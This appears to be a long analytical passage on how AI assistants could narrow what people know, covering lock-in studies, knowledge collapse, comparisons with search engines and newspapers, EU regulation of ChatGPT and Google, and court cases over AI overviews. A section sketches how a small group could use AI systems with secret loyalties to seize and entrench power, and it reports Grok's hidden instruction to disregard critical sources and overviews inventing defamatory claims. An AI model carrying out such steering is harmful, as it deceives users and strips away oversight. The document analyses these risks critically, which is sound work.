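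Wright and colleagues also found that answers in most model families had become more varied over three years. Letting models search the web increased variety, while larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score is not always better. The phrase "vicious cycle" comes from the senior researcher, Isabelle Augenstein. NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses* quotes her as saying that popular content could become even more dominant. That worry is reasonable, but the researchers did not train models on their own answers or observe what readers learned.

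### When people stop finding things out

Good answers can also reduce the supply of new knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which a person who studies a problem learns something about her own case and adds a little to what everyone knows. Someone learning to invest, for example, works out how much risk she can bear and also learns how bonds work. If an AI system gives her good personal advice, she sensibly studies less, but she then adds less to what everyone knows. In the model, shared knowledge eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response to good advice.

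*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this depends on how strongly people's effort responds, which the model's authors did not measure, and on the increasingly doubtful assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. An extension of the model partly meets the second objection by letting AI produce some new knowledge, in which case shared knowledge falls to a low level instead of to nothing. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations do not overlap, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

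Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Other research found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute. These findings suggest that people are contributing less to both sites, but they do not establish that people know less, since many of the questions people stopped posting may already have been answered.

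### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the feedback loop between users and assistants could make a population permanently confident of something false. In its mathematical model, many users and one assistant try to estimate the same number. Each round, every user makes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the assistant's estimate. The assistant then learns from the users' combined estimates. Neither side accounts for its own earlier opinion coming back to it, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

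Suppose there are 100 users, and each side gives the other's stated confidence a weight of 0.2. One unit of confidence from the assistant adds 0.2 to each user's confidence. The assistant then adds up 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 units, although nobody has learned anything new. The general condition for lock-in is

(number of users) × (assistant's trust in each user) × (users' trust in the assistant) > 1

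Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the value is below 1, but above 1 the repeated confidence grows so quickly that new measurements can no longer correct the error. The value can stay below 1 even in a large population, because an assistant with a million users may give each of them very little weight.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the simulated people's views moved towards one extreme. A language model's simulation of people deferring to an authority is weak evidence of how real people behave.

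Their data on real people came from about 167,000 users' conversations with ChatGPT over a year. On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. By the main measure, the trend turned downward when each of three updated versions arrived. A comparison that followed individual heavy users found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence. It concerns what people typed to a chatbot, which can change with the tasks they use it for even if their beliefs stay the same.

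### Control that would be hard to reverse

Lock-in can involve values as well as facts, and Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example. An assistant trained on European writing from 1700 would probably have described slavery as normal and its few opponents as cranks. If people had formed their opinions by consulting it, and later assistants had learned from those people, abolitionists would have had a harder time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean one set of values persisting for an extremely long time. He argues that advanced AI could make this possible, partly because software can be copied exactly and can last indefinitely.

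A group that wanted to stay in power could use the loop deliberately. Peter and colleagues warn that if a few models distribute most knowledge, a few institutions, often private companies, will again decide which knowledge spreads. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect that AI agents could also act as archivists, and so influence what later generations can find. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group might gain power in the first place. Seizing a country has usually required many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI systems could do much of these people's work, and developers could build secret loyalties into the systems.

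Together, these arguments suggest how such a group might keep its power:

1. It has the main assistants leave out rival parties, past protests and other ways of governing.
2. People who might object do not learn of alternatives. The assistants do not lead them to others who agree, so each may think that he is alone.
3. Their own writing leaves the alternatives out, and later models learn from it.
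4. The group eventually has little need to steer the answers, because hardly any text contradicts them.

Something like the last step has happened without AI. Peterson notes that Christian communities copied approved texts and neglected or banned others, so people now know the early religious teacher Basilides only through writers who denounced him. But this kind of political lock-in would require people to depend on the controlled assistants for most of what they know and have little contact with foreigners, old books or one another. No country has come close to this with AI, so the argument rests on theory and older examples of censorship.

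### Why the narrowing might not last

One reply is that people will keep making new observations, and Le's model of users gives a reason to expect this. Each person can ask an AI for almost nothing or find out the truth at a cost c, where being right is worth 1. If the AI is right more often than 1 − c, asking is the better choice, so fewer people investigate and later versions get worse. If it is right less often, more people investigate and later versions improve. Accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, which is 70% if c is 0.3. To stay at 70% when 5% of facts change between versions, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found out for themselves.

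Knowledge survives in this model, but people end up no better off than they were without AI, unless investigation is harder for some of them than for others or they can check answers easily. If the cost of checking is set at 0.05, the average benefit rises from 0.70 to 0.93. By the same formula, a government that doubled the cost of investigation, perhaps by closing archives and jailing reporters, would lower the AI's accuracy to 40%. The reply therefore holds only if investigation doesn't become too difficult and its results reach the models. Developers and users must also recognize when they are seeing the same opinions repeated, since the users in Qiu and colleagues' model keep making observations and still end up wrong.

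Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for fresh and varied data, because users will leave an assistant that is out of date. Wright and colleagues measured growing variety, which suggests that developers can make progress. Keeping old text also helps. In Le's experiment, models trained on all the earlier text as well as the new text lost no rare words, though old text can't provide information about new events.

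This reply holds only if developers can tell original reporting from recycled AI text and don't discard unusual material when they filter for quality. When Le kept only the half of each model's output that most resembled a reference text, 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when he kept a random half. Developers must also want variety, and a group trying to entrench itself would have no reason to buy its opponents' writing.

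The last reply is that earlier information monopolies decayed. China's Qin dynasty ordered the burning of rival schools' books in 213 BC and fell within ten years. Soviet censorship lasted about seventy years, then collapsed soon after Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed it. Such systems depended on officials who could disobey and rulers who died, and foreigners kept the forbidden books. AI could remove some of these weaknesses by replacing the officials and carrying out a dead ruler's instructions. Monopolies would then probably decay only if independent countries, archives or copies of open-weight models survived and people had some reason to consult them. The students in Chen and Yang's experiment mostly ignored foreign news until encouraged to read it.

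Decay can also take a very long time. After the Qin fell, the Han dynasty made Confucianism its official doctrine, which dominated the education of Chinese officials for most of the next two thousand years. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the earth goes round the sun, but astronomers largely neglected the idea until Copernicus revived it about eighteen centuries later.

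## Where the comparison with search engines holds and fails

In the late 1990s, long before AI assistants existed, critics worried about search engine companies' control over what people could find. Some of their fears turned out to be exaggerated. This is a reason for optimism about assistants only if they share the features that limited the harm from search.

### What critics feared from search engines

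In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that a page no search engine lists hardly exists for most readers. At the time, no single engine had indexed more than about 16% of the web. Engines tended to favour pages that many others linked to, and some sold places in their results, so Introna and Nissenbaum expected popular and wealthy sites to crowd out the rest. They doubted that competition would help, because people who have never heard of a page have no reason to leave the engine that omitted it. They wanted engines to disclose their ranking rules and governments to support fairer alternatives.

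Later evidence supported only part of this. In 2006 Santo Fortunato and colleagues found that popular sites received far less traffic than the critics' reasoning predicted. People search for many different, specific things, so a small site about beekeeping can come first when someone asks about bees. News was more concentrated. In an audit published in 2019, Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos found that 20 outlets accounted for more than half of the articles in Google's Top Stories box.

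Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson were more worried about deliberate manipulation. In *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), they reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the early experiments, Americans chose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia after using a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. Everyone could read the same 30 web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate ranked highest, while others saw pages favouring her opponent ranked highest. The slanted rankings increased the number of people who supported the promoted candidate by 20% or more, for example from 50 in a hundred to 60, and many participants did not notice the slant. The effect was smaller, though still clear, among Indians choosing in their own 2014 election.

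Two years later Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with warnings. Slanted rankings shifted preferences by 39% without a warning, 22.1% with a simple one and 13.8% with a detailed one. The effect disappeared when pages favouring the two candidates alternated down the list, so that readers saw the rival accounts side by side.

These experiments measured what a dishonest search company could do, but nobody has shown that a company did it. Robertson and other researchers later recorded what Americans saw on Google during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Google showed Democrats and Republicans fairly similar news, but the news people went on to read was more partisan and less reliable than what Google had shown them. Users' own choices mattered more than the ranking. An assistant leaves less room for such choices, good or bad, because its users start with an answer instead of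 a list of results.

### Conduit, editor or adviser

*Speech Engines* (2014), by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, compares three views of search engines. One view treats a search engine as a conduit that carries websites' speech to readers, so websites can demand equal treatment, as callers can from a telephone company. Another treats it as an editor whose ranking is its own speech, which leaves it free to omit any site. An American judge took roughly the editor view in 2014, in a suit brought by supporters of democracy in China against Baidu for omitting their writings from its results in the United States. He held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice.

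Grimmelmann preferred to treat a search engine as an adviser that gives users its opinion about which pages will help them. On this view, a search engine may make mistakes, but it must not be disloyal by giving users results that it does not consider the most relevant.

An assistant is a conduit only when it quotes a page or opens one the user has named. It usually answers in its own words, and a website's owner could not sensibly demand an equal share of one paragraph. Pool's rule that a monopoly must carry everyone's messages is therefore unworkable for such answers.

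The editor view fits better, because an assistant selects and arranges material, though most editors publish other people's articles. But this view does little for users, because a provider with an editor's freedom could leave out the surgeon for any reason, and a dissatisfied user could only go elsewhere.

The adviser view describes assistants even better than search engines. Someone who asks an assistant why hospital waiting times fell wants an honest judgement, and usually acts on it without consulting anyone else. The duty of loyalty also gives a usable test. In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt instructing it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. The instruction was disloyal to anyone who asked about the subject, whether or not those sources were right, because it made Grok disregard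 pages based on whom they criticized.

Advertising will test the same duty. OpenAI shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users in 31 European countries and says they do not affect the answers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature*. Introna and Nissenbaum worried about the same kind of influence in search engines that sold places in their results.

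A loyal provider may give its honest opinion and still leave out a great deal if post-training has unintentionally narrowed its model's answers. Even a scrupulous adviser has considerable power over people who never ask anybody else.

### Five protections that search results offer

A list of search results protects readers in ways that don't depend on the search company's good intentions. Assistants provide some of the same protection, but how much varies from one answer to the next.

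| Protection | List of search results | Answer with quotations and links | Answer without a web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival sources stay visible | Yes, mainly on the first page | Only those it cites | No |
| The user chooses among them | Yes | Only by opening the links | No |
| The provider does not write the statement | Mostly | Only in the quotations | No |
| Outsiders can inspect the ranking | The order, but not the reasons | The citations, but not the pages it passed over | No |
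| Switching is easy | Yes, though few people do | Yes, though habits and saved conversations discourage it | The same |

Links keep rival sources visible only if there are enough of them. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems on 11,000 real search queries. Google's ordinary results listed nine or ten pages per query. GPT-4o mini, a small model, typically cited three when using web search. Google's AI overviews cited seven on average, but they appeared for only 57.8% of queries.

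The systems also drew on different mixes of sites. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of Google's ordinary results but only 0.1% of GPT's citations. Huang and colleagues call the result "answer bubbles", in which two people can ask the same question on different products and get different accounts without knowing it. Someone who used both would benefit from the difference, but most regular users of chatbot apps use only one.

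A cited source may contribute little to the answer. Huang and colleagues estimated how much of the answer each cited page supported. In Google's AI overviews, social media and forum pages supported 22 percentage points less than the average for the sources cited alongside them. A list of links can therefore make an answer's sources look more varied than the text reflects. The researchers acknowledge that this measure cannot show whether the answers should have drawn more on the less-used pages.

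Readers using a search engine choose which accounts to read from a list of results before anyone summarizes them. An assistant summarizes the accounts first, so readers can open its links only to check the answer. They can recover some choice by asking for the strongest opposing accounts, with a quotation and a link for each. The answer then resembles an annotated list of search results, although the assistant still decides which accounts to include.

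Google has long placed a passage copied from a web page, called a featured snippet, above its ordinary results. A reader can trace a mistake in a snippet to that page, but a mistake in an AI overview may come from the page or from the summary. Huang and colleagues cite an audit in which Google's snippets and overviews disagreed on 33% of queries about baby care and pregnancy, so the difference matters even within one company's products.

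Writing the answer also gives the provider control over how confident it sounds. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT's answers without web search, 1.5% with it and 1.0% of Google's overviews. Words of certainty also fell, though less steeply, from 1.0% in GPT's answers without web search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in Google's overviews, so it is not quite accurate to say, as Huang and colleagues do, that hedging is removed while confident language survives. They also did not compare the answers' tone with that of the cited pages, so the systems may not have removed any doubt that the pages expressed.

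Nobody outside Google knows the complete formula its search engine uses to rank pages, but anyone can type a query, see which page comes first and check again next week. *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) describes two obstacles to checking AI answers this way. Even experts who understand language models in general usually cannot explain why one answer mentions a fact and omits another. Companies also keep their training methods and test results private. Pattison and colleagues say AI summaries replace the visible links with "a single, pre-digested verdict". That description fits chatbots better than AI overviews, which leave the ordinary results underneath.

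Switching between search engines has always been easy in principle. Yet Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on other companies' browsers and devices, which suggests it did not expect people to choose a search engine each time they searched. An assistant is just as easy to leave at first but becomes harder to replace once it remembers years of a user's conversations.

Regulators are trying to make switching easier. From July 2027, Google must let Android users call up a rival assistant by voice and have it act in other apps, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Britain's competition authority has proposed adding AI assistants to the screens that ask Android and Chrome users to choose a search engine.

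### What readers do with an AI answer

These protections do little if nobody uses them. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center examined about 69,000 Google searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result about half as often when an AI summary appeared, and they hardly ever opened the pages the summary cited. Google replied that total clicks from its search engine had stayed about the same over the year, but it published few details.

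An experiment at the *Washington Post* had a more encouraging result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed how 37,561 readers used the newspaper's search page in October and early November 2024. One group saw ordinary results, while the other saw the same kind of results below an AI answer citing up to five articles.

| After a search | Google users, without and with an AI summary | *Washington Post* readers, effect of an AI answer |
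|---|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary result | 15% and 8% | Down 21 points |
| Opened a cited source | 1% with a summary | Up 14 points |
| Ended the session | 16% and 26% | No change, about 21% in both groups |

The *Post*'s readers also searched again more often, by 11 points, and browsed elsewhere on the site less often, by 5.

The readers' purposes probably explain much of the contrast. Many people ask Google for a fact and leave once they have it, while someone who searches a newspaper's website has usually come to read. The links in the *Post*'s answers also led to other *Post* articles, and the readers had already chosen that newspaper, so opening one took little effort or trust.

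The Pew figures come from ordinary use, and Google produces summaries for some kinds of question more than others. If those questions need fewer clicks anyway, the summaries did not cause the whole difference in clicks. The *Post* assigned its readers at random, which removes most of this problem.

The 14-point rise in cited sources may be partly due to how Lee and colleagues counted them. They counted an article as a cited source if an AI answer had already cited it in that session, apparently even if the reader opened it from the ordinary results. Some of the 21-point fall in ordinary results may therefore be clicks that were reclassified as cited sources. Across both kinds, the share of searches that led directly to an article fell by about 7 points. Readers made up for this by searching 29% more often, and opened 6% more articles overall.

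AI answers also broadened the topics that readers saw. Lee and colleagues calculated how many equally common topics would give the same variety as each reader's actual mix, and the average rose from 4.58 to 5.55. The ten most popular topics' share of what the average reader saw fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. Readers also had more in common, since the proportion who saw something about the newspaper's most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%. This is evidence against the fear that AI search will confine each reader to a narrow range of topics that few others see.

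Almost all the extra breadth for individual readers came from the answers, because the articles people opened were not clearly more varied than before. The researchers counted an answer as consumed whenever it appeared on the screen, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. A reader who glanced at one line of an answer citing five articles would therefore count as having read about the topics of all five.

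More importantly, every article came from the *Washington Post*, so the range of topics widened only within a single newspaper. Lee and colleagues warn that readers of a service such as Google's might see more topics while a few publishers supply most of the sources. A reader could learn about hospital waiting times, nurses' pay and a closed maternity ward, yet see only one account of each.

The three studies' findings are compatible because they measure different things. *Answer Bubbles* compared what systems select and write, without observing any readers. Pew measured whether people go on to other websites, and the *Post* experiment measured the range of subjects they encounter within a single website. For someone worried about a single controller, the Pew figures matter most, because a rival account cannot correct an answer if readers never open it.

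### ChatGPT as a search engine in European law

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the category with the strictest rules for search engines under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online intermediaries. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this designation. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, and ChatGPT's search function alone had more than three times as many.

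*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The legal scholar Marco Bassini explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that a summary can therefore count as a result, just as a list of links can.

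Bassini also notes that the Act regulates intermediaries, which European law treats as essentially neutral towards other people's content, but ChatGPT appears to create most of its own output. The legal comparison with search engines therefore holds for how ChatGPT finds information but is weaker on who writes the answer.

If the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook, OpenAI might have argued that ChatGPT's answers were users' content, for which platforms are generally not liable, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. Two assistants that give the same answer about waiting times could therefore fall under different rules.

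OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to fundamental rights, elections and public security. Search Engine Journal lists further duties, including a yearly outside audit, a public archive of advertisements and data access for approved researchers. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

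Giving researchers access could do the most to restore one of the protections that search results offer. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Act requires companies to assess risks to media pluralism, and conclude that OpenAI should have to examine how ChatGPT selects and cites publishers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's right of access for researchers to investigate whether Google's AI overviews are taking readers away from news sites. Researchers might also use it to ask OpenAI which pages ChatGPT retrieves but leaves out of its answers.

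Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the published reports do not establish whether companies keep users safe. Auditors can expose a failure, but they need the Commission to act on it. Pornhub's auditor found for the second year running that the site did not comply with its duty to protect minors, and the site still refused to introduce the age checks that officials wanted.

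It is unclear how far the designation applies when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. The Next Web, citing Politico, says a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the new duties, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. That conversation could influence a voter far more than a list of names. It may also cite no sources, which leaves the user with the fewest protections. ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search, so a user could move in and out of the law's strictest protection without noticing.

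The gap may prove smaller than this suggests. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. The Commission can also investigate any related system, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). But the Commission designated Snapchat's social network and not its private messaging. These commentators' readings were provisional, because the full decision on ChatGPT was still unpublished when they wrote in early September.

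### Ordering Google to share its search data

The designation lets outsiders examine a concentrated source. A decision of July 16, 2026, under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, requires Google to share data from its search engine with rivals, including chatbots that search the web. That decision is meant to make sources less concentrated.

Google learns from its users. If many people search for "jaguar" and then immediately for the car maker, it can suggest the second search to the next person. If users skip the first result and open the fourth, it can move the fourth up. A small search engine rarely gets an unusual query often enough to learn from it, so its results are worse and it attracts fewer users, which leaves it with even less data. The Commission thinks this is why Google's assistants are better at finding web pages than rivals whose language models are just as innovative.

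Google had offered to license some of this data since March 2024. It withheld a query unless at least 30 signed-in users had typed it in the same words in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, this removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. The data was four and a half months old on average, and a full quarterly set for Europe cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. One company took a licence, but only for a small sample.

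The new terms are much more generous. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says Google must share what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked on, possibly within seven days. Google must remove names and rare terms, and group each user with at least 1,000 others who have the same location, language and type of device. It can normally charge only enough to cover its costs and earn a reasonable return. Recipients may use the data to improve their search services for up to five years, but not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

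During the public consultation, Google contacted more than 60 organizations and individuals with its criticisms. At least 30 of them then wrote to the Commission, mostly expressing similar views, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits. An official who counted these as 30 independent opinions would have made the same mistake as a reader who counts 11 newspapers reprinting one news agency's story as 11 independent sources.

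The order could help disperse control over retrieval. Many rivals currently show results from a larger search engine, so one company's ranking reaches users under several names. With better data, more of them could build their own indexes, as at least one company is already doing. But the remedy has the same weakness as the one in the Associated Press case, which gave more newspapers access to the same agency's reports. If every assistant learns what is relevant from the behaviour of Google's users, they may all miss the same pages. The ban on copying Google's results should reduce this danger but not remove it.

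The conditions also favour established companies. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the European Union and two years in the business there, or, if it is newer than that, more than €50 million in investment. A newspaper or university that wanted to run its own assistant would probably not qualify. OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant, probably would, so the order may weaken Google's hold on search by strengthening OpenAI.

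Google must start sharing the data in January 2027 unless a court intervenes. CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* reports that Google challenged the order on September 29, 2026, and also asked the court to suspend it, arguing that sharing would seriously harm users' privacy. The court had not ruled on the suspension by November 2, according to Macfarlanes. Google has a stronger argument than earlier companies that failed to get similar rules suspended, because it could not get the data back if it later won.

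American courts have also ordered Google to share data and search results with competitors. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a technical committee told the judge in November 2026 that Google could share results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means basing an assistant's answers on retrieved pages. Such a block would rule out the use that matters most for dispersing retrieval among assistants.

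A law requiring a company to supply its rivals cannot make people use them. A University of Antwerp analysis, cited by PPC Land, found that earlier measures under the Digital Markets Act had moved about six million people in the European Union to the Firefox browser. Google kept about 90% of the search market. Many of those who switched probably went on using Google, Firefox's default search engine.

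## Where the comparison with the press holds and fails

Newspapers have often been partisan and careless, yet they have helped to keep people free. They could do this because they had many owners, and each paper printed one text that anyone could read and rivals could attack. Most had a known political line, employed reporters who found new facts, and could be sued for what they printed. An assistant selects and composes much as an editor does, but it only partly shares these features.

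Visits to AI sites are more concentrated than visits to news sites in a typical country. Ownership of the press can be concentrated too, since many American cities have had only one daily newspaper for decades. But readers in those cities could order a paper from elsewhere that did its own reporting, whereas rival AI assistants are trained on largely the same text.

A known political line helps readers because they can allow for it. Someone who reads in the *Telegraph* that a Labour minister has failed knows to check what the *Guardian* said. OpenAI and Anthropic promise that their assistants will have no line, while xAI comes closer to declaring one by advertising Grok as "non-woke". Real neutrality would be better than a declared slant for someone who consults only an assistant, but he can't tell from the answers he gets whether the company is keeping its promise. Knowing about a slant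 also doesn't fully protect people, since Fisher and colleagues found that a model's bias can influence even those who recognize it.

### A text that everyone can read

If a newspaper misreports the waiting-time figures, its rivals can buy a copy, quote the sentence and explain the error. The paper can't deny having printed it, and a library will still have the page in ten years. An AI assistant, however, gives each answer to one person and words the next one differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a case about Google's AI overviews, a Berlin regional court noted that the software writes new text for every query, so nobody can be sure of getting the same answer twice.

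People who want to complain about an answer may therefore have to prove that it existed. Two Munich publishers sued Google over AI overviews in LG München I (2026), and Google would not admit that its search page had shown the texts. The publishers had to produce emails with copies attached and a printout of the results page.

In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including that he had a criminal conviction and had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Google argued that he had not shown who received the statements. A newspaper could hardly make that argument about its front page. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected it at this early stage, partly because two people had approached Starbuck about such claims. Starbuck also alleged that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him, but he got that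 number from Google's AI, and Google replied that his whole case depends on the AI being unreliable about him.

Newspapers seldom correct themselves. The journalism researcher Scott Maier found in 2007 that American dailies had corrected fewer than 2% of the articles that their own sources said contained factual errors. Rivals and critics do more to keep papers in check, but they need the printed text to do so. Grok's praise of Hitler quickly became a scandal, partly because Grok posts many of its replies publicly on X, where anyone can quote them.

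A critic cannot demonstrate a subtler change by quoting a single answer. Suppose an update raises the share of answers that leave out the surgeon from 30% to 45%. If she collects 20 answers before the update and 20 after, she will typically find six omissions and then nine, a difference that chance often produces. With 400 answers each time, she would expect 120 and 180, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. But she has to collect the first 400 before the update, when she has no reason to suspect anything.

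An outside laboratory could solve this problem by putting the same few thousand questions to every version of an assistant and publishing the answers, which would give rivals and journalists a common text to quote. Some questions would have to stay secret until after the test so that companies could not train their models on them. If providers also kept old versions available, researchers could use them to check a suspicion, as historians do with old newspapers.

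Neither measure shows what real users read, because an answer can depend on what the user said earlier. Researchers need anonymized samples of actual conversations to see that, and they may be able to request ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI under the European Union's rules for very large search engines. Even then, fewer people will read a table of omission rates than a rival newspaper's attack on a false headline.

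### Answering for what is printed

The Munich case tested whether Google is responsible for an AI overview as a newspaper is for an article. When someone typed a publishing house's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, people who accepted the suggestion saw an overview that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices. It described how the publisher supposedly lured customers into subscriptions and advised readers on how to respond. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. One page it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

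The publisher and a related company complained on February 2. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. A similar overview still appeared on February 10, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On May 28 the court granted an interim injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

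Google argued that it only ran a search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine normally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that search engines cannot check every page they list. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on.

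They also held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The victims could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims, so they would have had little protection if Google were not liable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

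Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German press law makes a publisher liable for a front-page claim that is complete in itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges also said that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Even people who did check would often find no support for a correct answer. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of the overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked pages did not support 56% of those correct answers.

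Google told The Decoder that it designs overviews to reflect what is on the web, that they can miss context just as search results can, and that people can dig deeper. The company has said it will appeal and, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, thinks the case is about "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews generally work. That argument is reasonable because the judges relied heavily on claims the AI had invented, so an overview that stayed close to its sources might fare better in court.

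Four days later, a Berlin court ruled on a complaint from a perfume distributor, which objected that Google's overviews named its brands while listing cheap imitations. The court held that Google had merely created a new format for search results and had not used the trademarks itself. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, concludes that the rulings need not conflict, because the overviews in the Berlin case largely repeated what the linked pages said. But the Berlin court also found that Google had no influence over which sources its answers used, which is hard to accept because Google designs the ranking.

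Liability would not help the surgeon, since leaving her out defames nobody. It could make omissions more common, because a provider that risks a fine for false accusations may train its assistant to avoid true ones too. The Munich judges increased this risk by giving an AI's opinion less protection than a person's, on the grounds that the opinion is an algorithm's result and not anyone's conviction. A company that does cheat its customers might find it easier to keep that fact out of an assistant's answers than out of a newspaper.

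American law protects publishers more, because a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Starbuck first alerted Google in December 2023, and all 22 statements in his lawsuit came after two further letters to its legal department. Google had assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams let the case proceed without deciding the question. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she would not yet dismiss his theory that Google built a political bias into its model, although he also got this from the chatbot. If the two sides exchange evidence, he may obtain company records that no outside researcher has seen.

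### Whether the law may require variety

Some governments have tried to make publishers and broadcasters carry opposing views. In 1964 a small Pennsylvania radio station broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who demanded free time to reply. Federal rules entitled him to it, and the Supreme Court upheld them in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the government had to choose who got a licence and could require licence holders to let others be heard. It put listeners' interest in hearing different views ahead of the broadcaster's wish to choose what to air. The Federal Communications Commission dropped its broader requirement of balanced coverage in 1987.

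A similar Florida law let political candidates reply free of charge in newspapers that had attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it against the *Miami Herald*. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. He set out at length the argument that a few companies controlled the news and that newcomers could not afford to compete with them, but he held that the government may not tell editors what to print. He also feared that editors would avoid controversy so that they would not have to print replies.

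*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes editorial choices when it compiles a feed by its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views.

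The reasoning in *Red Lion* would be hard to extend to an assistant, because no government hands out a limited number of licences to run one. The high cost of training a model is more like the cost of starting a newspaper, which Burger did not accept as a reason to make newspapers print replies. If an assistant's answers are its provider's speech, *Tornillo* would probably defeat a law requiring every answer about waiting times to quote a dissenting surgeon. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that *Moody* also protects a company's choice of training data and the aims and limits it gives a model. Antitrust remedies like the one in *Associated Press v. United States* remain available, because they regulate how companies do business, not what they say.

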